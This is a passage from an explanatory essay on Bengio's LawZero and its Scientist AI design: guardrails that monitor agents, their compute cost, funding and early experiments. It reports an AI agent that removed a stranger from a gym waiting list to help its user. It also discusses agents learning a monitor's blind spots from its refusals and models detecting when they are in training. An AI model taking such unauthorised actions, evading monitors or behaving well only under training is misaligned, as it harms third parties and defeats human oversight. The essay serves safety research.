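LawZero can avoid competing with agents if companies use the Predictor to check them. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) describe an incident that shows what such a check might do. An Australian man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked an AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent discovered that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by removing the person at the front of the list, and then couldn't undo the change.

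A guardrail could have blocked the cancellation, but only if the Predictor had the right details. Given only that the agent was about to cancel a booking, it might have treated the booking as the user's. Lu and Bengio therefore want separate software to gather the context of each action, along with other safeguards, such as limits on what an agent can access.

Wiblin estimated that a guardrail as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing power a developer needs, because the developer would have to train two models. Bengio called this "roughly right". If a company split a fixed budget evenly between the two, its agent would be about five months behind a rival's agent with no guardrail, by the same arithmetic as for any twofold safety tax. Several companies could reduce the extra computing power each needs by sharing one guardrail. They would also need computing power to run it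 whenever an agent did something important.

A guardrail smaller than the agent would need less compute, and Bengio thinks it might be enough because it would specialise in predicting harm. But when he launched LawZero in June 2025, he said the guardrail had to be "at least as smart" as the agent, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. That earlier requirement seems safer. To predict whether a piece of code is harmful, a guardrail has to work out what the code does, and a capable agent may write code that a smaller model can't analyse.

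Even a large guardrail will make mistakes, and an agent could find them by learning from the guardrail's refusals. Bengio calls a fully adversarial contest "hopeless" for the guardrail. As a partial remedy, Lu and Bengio suggest a second monitor that watches through a one-way channel, so the agent gets no response to learn from.

A guardrail is still the easiest version of Scientist AI to sell, because companies already use other AI models to monitor their agents. Wiblin pointed out that Anthropic had used its Mythos model to monitor Mythos. A monitor trained differently from the agent would be less likely to share its faults. Even the critic who expects Scientist AI to fall behind would like to see this version.

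### Retraining an existing model

LawZero could also take an existing model and fine-tune it with the Scientist AI objective and tagged data. This would cost much less than training from scratch and produce a more capable model than LawZero could afford to train that way. But the model would lack the mathematical guarantee, which requires all of its training to follow the rules. Bengio would prefer to start from a model that hasn't yet had reinforcement learning, and he thinks the result would "probably" be fine.

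Bengio wants to measure honesty and capability as the fine-tuning continues, and hopes that deception will become rarer while capability stays the same. But if most open-weight models score lower on benchmarks after any fine-tuning, a lower score won't show that the new objective did harm. He suspects that developers fitted those models too closely to the benchmarks. LawZero could fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same amount of ordinary text and compare the two, or use new tests that no developer has seen.

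LawZero also plans to train small models from scratch, with fewer than 10 billion weights, and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size and training data. This would be the fairest test of the design, but it would not show whether the results hold for much larger models.

### How a predictor becomes an agent

The most ambitious version is an agent built on the Predictor. For each possible action $a$ in a situation $x$, the scaffold asks for the probability that the action achieves the user's goal without causing harm:

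$$\text{score}(a) = Q(\text{goal achieved and no harm} \mid a, x)$$

It then carries out the action with the highest score, provided that the guardrail allows it. This is Karnofsky's tool with the last step added. Here are some invented numbers for the man on the gym's waiting list, which assume that success and harm are independent:

| Action | He gets a place | Somebody is harmed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
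| Stay on the list | 20% | 0.1% | 20% |
| Ask the gym for an extra place | 35% | 0.1% | 35% |
| Remove the three people ahead of him | 60% | 95% | 3% |

An agent that cared only about the place would remove the other people, while the scaffold would ask the gym. But if the Predictor wrongly put the chance of harm from removing them at 5%, that action would score 57% and be chosen. A system that searches for the highest score will tend to find the Predictor's mistakes, much as LeCun's planner would find errors in its cost functions.

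Bengio proposes two defences against this. In one, the Predictor would estimate how reliable each of its answers is. If it estimated the harm at 5% but gave a range reaching 60%, a cautious scaffold would use the higher figure. The score would fall to 24%, and the scaffold would ask the gym after all. This defence fails if the Predictor has high confidence in a wrong answer.

The other defence is to use one network both to choose actions and to predict harm. LawZero would control the training of both abilities. Unlike the training of a separate agent, this training would avoid optimising the choice of actions too strongly where the harm estimates were uncertain.

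Bengio claims that the mathematics for the Predictor extends to this agent, so that it would have an exponentially small chance of achieving a harmful goal that was also "challenging", meaning one that a randomly initialised network could achieve only by incredible luck. This is little reassurance about the gym, where one wrong estimate is enough to do the damage. The July 2026 theorem doesn't cover agents, and LawZero doesn't appear to have published a proof for this version.

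Scoring also takes computing power. A task with 50 steps and 20 possible actions at each step needs 1,000 scores, even if the scaffold looks only one step ahead. Training the network to propose good actions directly would reduce the computation needed, which may be another reason to train both abilities together.

### Money and experiments

Bengio says the agentic version would need about as much computing power as the best models at the time, and that LawZero could not pay for this alone. He estimates that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions. LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropists by the time of the interview.

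In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing facilities in Canada. Bengio had said that hundreds of millions would be enough for a proof of concept, which might persuade others to pay for the full-scale model. Even if the design carried no safety tax, a project with a twentieth of a rival's computing power would be nearly two years behind at recent growth rates.

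The experimental evidence is thin. LawZero's research page listed one experiment in late November 2026, and it tested ordinary language models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it read one sentence, either by blanking out some signals or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence it had been reading when the disturbance occurred. Models with 8 to 32 billion weights could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance.

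Developers sometimes blank out signals during training and add noise when they use a model, so a model might be able to tell whether it is in training. This is a reason to worry about ordinary models, which might behave well only while training could change them, but it doesn't show that a Predictor would be better.

As of December 2026, LawZero does not appear to have published a direct comparison between Scientist AI and an ordinary model. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

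### Would companies change their recipe?

Sutton's objection to hand-built knowledge mostly doesn't apply to Scientist AI. People would have to decide which sources count as fact, but Bengio says engineers can do this for a whole database at a time, so the human work would depend on the number of sources, not the number of statements in them.

Nobody yet knows how large the safety tax is or whether it would grow. A Predictor could match its rivals on knowledge and still lose customers because it was awkward to use. In December 2026, thezvi found that GPT-6.2 Astra, then the latest frontier model, was intelligent enough but had become less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5.

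Wiblin asked why companies weren't already investing in Scientist AI if it might be more capable as well as safer. Bengio answered that they didn't really understand it, partly because he hadn't yet published the mathematics. He also thought they lacked attention more than money, since competition kept them working on small improvements to the current approach. A leading company that moved a fifth of its staff to a new design would fall behind if the design failed. Wiblin suggested that a company already losing the race might have more reason to take that risk.

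Many safety researchers have a similar reason to stay with the current approach. Wiblin imagined that fixing the worst faults in today's AI could reduce the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, in which case a perfect new design could remove only the remaining 10 percentage points. Bengio replied that people could do both, and that developing Scientist AI would cost a fraction of what the companies already spend. His reply is strongest if, as he fears, the fixes stop working once AI becomes clever enough to get around them.

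Banks and armed forces might be the first customers, because an unreliable agent could do them great damage and they might accept a less capable system. Bengio also hopes that a group of governments will pay for a full-scale model, which would give them a technology that the leading companies lack. The Canadian and German money is a small step toward this. He thinks governments would find it easier to demand proof of safety from every developer if one competitive system could provide it.

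Companies sometimes accept delays. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the leaders of both companies cited their own decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of their safety standards. A company that can tolerate a pause might also tolerate the five-month delay that a guardrail could cause, but it would be much harder to persuade one to start from scratch.

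Critics worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. In response, Bengio proposes releasing something useful at every stage, starting with a rough guardrail that may not meet all the conditions of the theorem. He expects the agentic version to take years. If the computing power used for the leading models keeps growing fivefold a year, a full-scale Predictor that LawZero starts training in two years would need about 25 times as much computing power as one started today.
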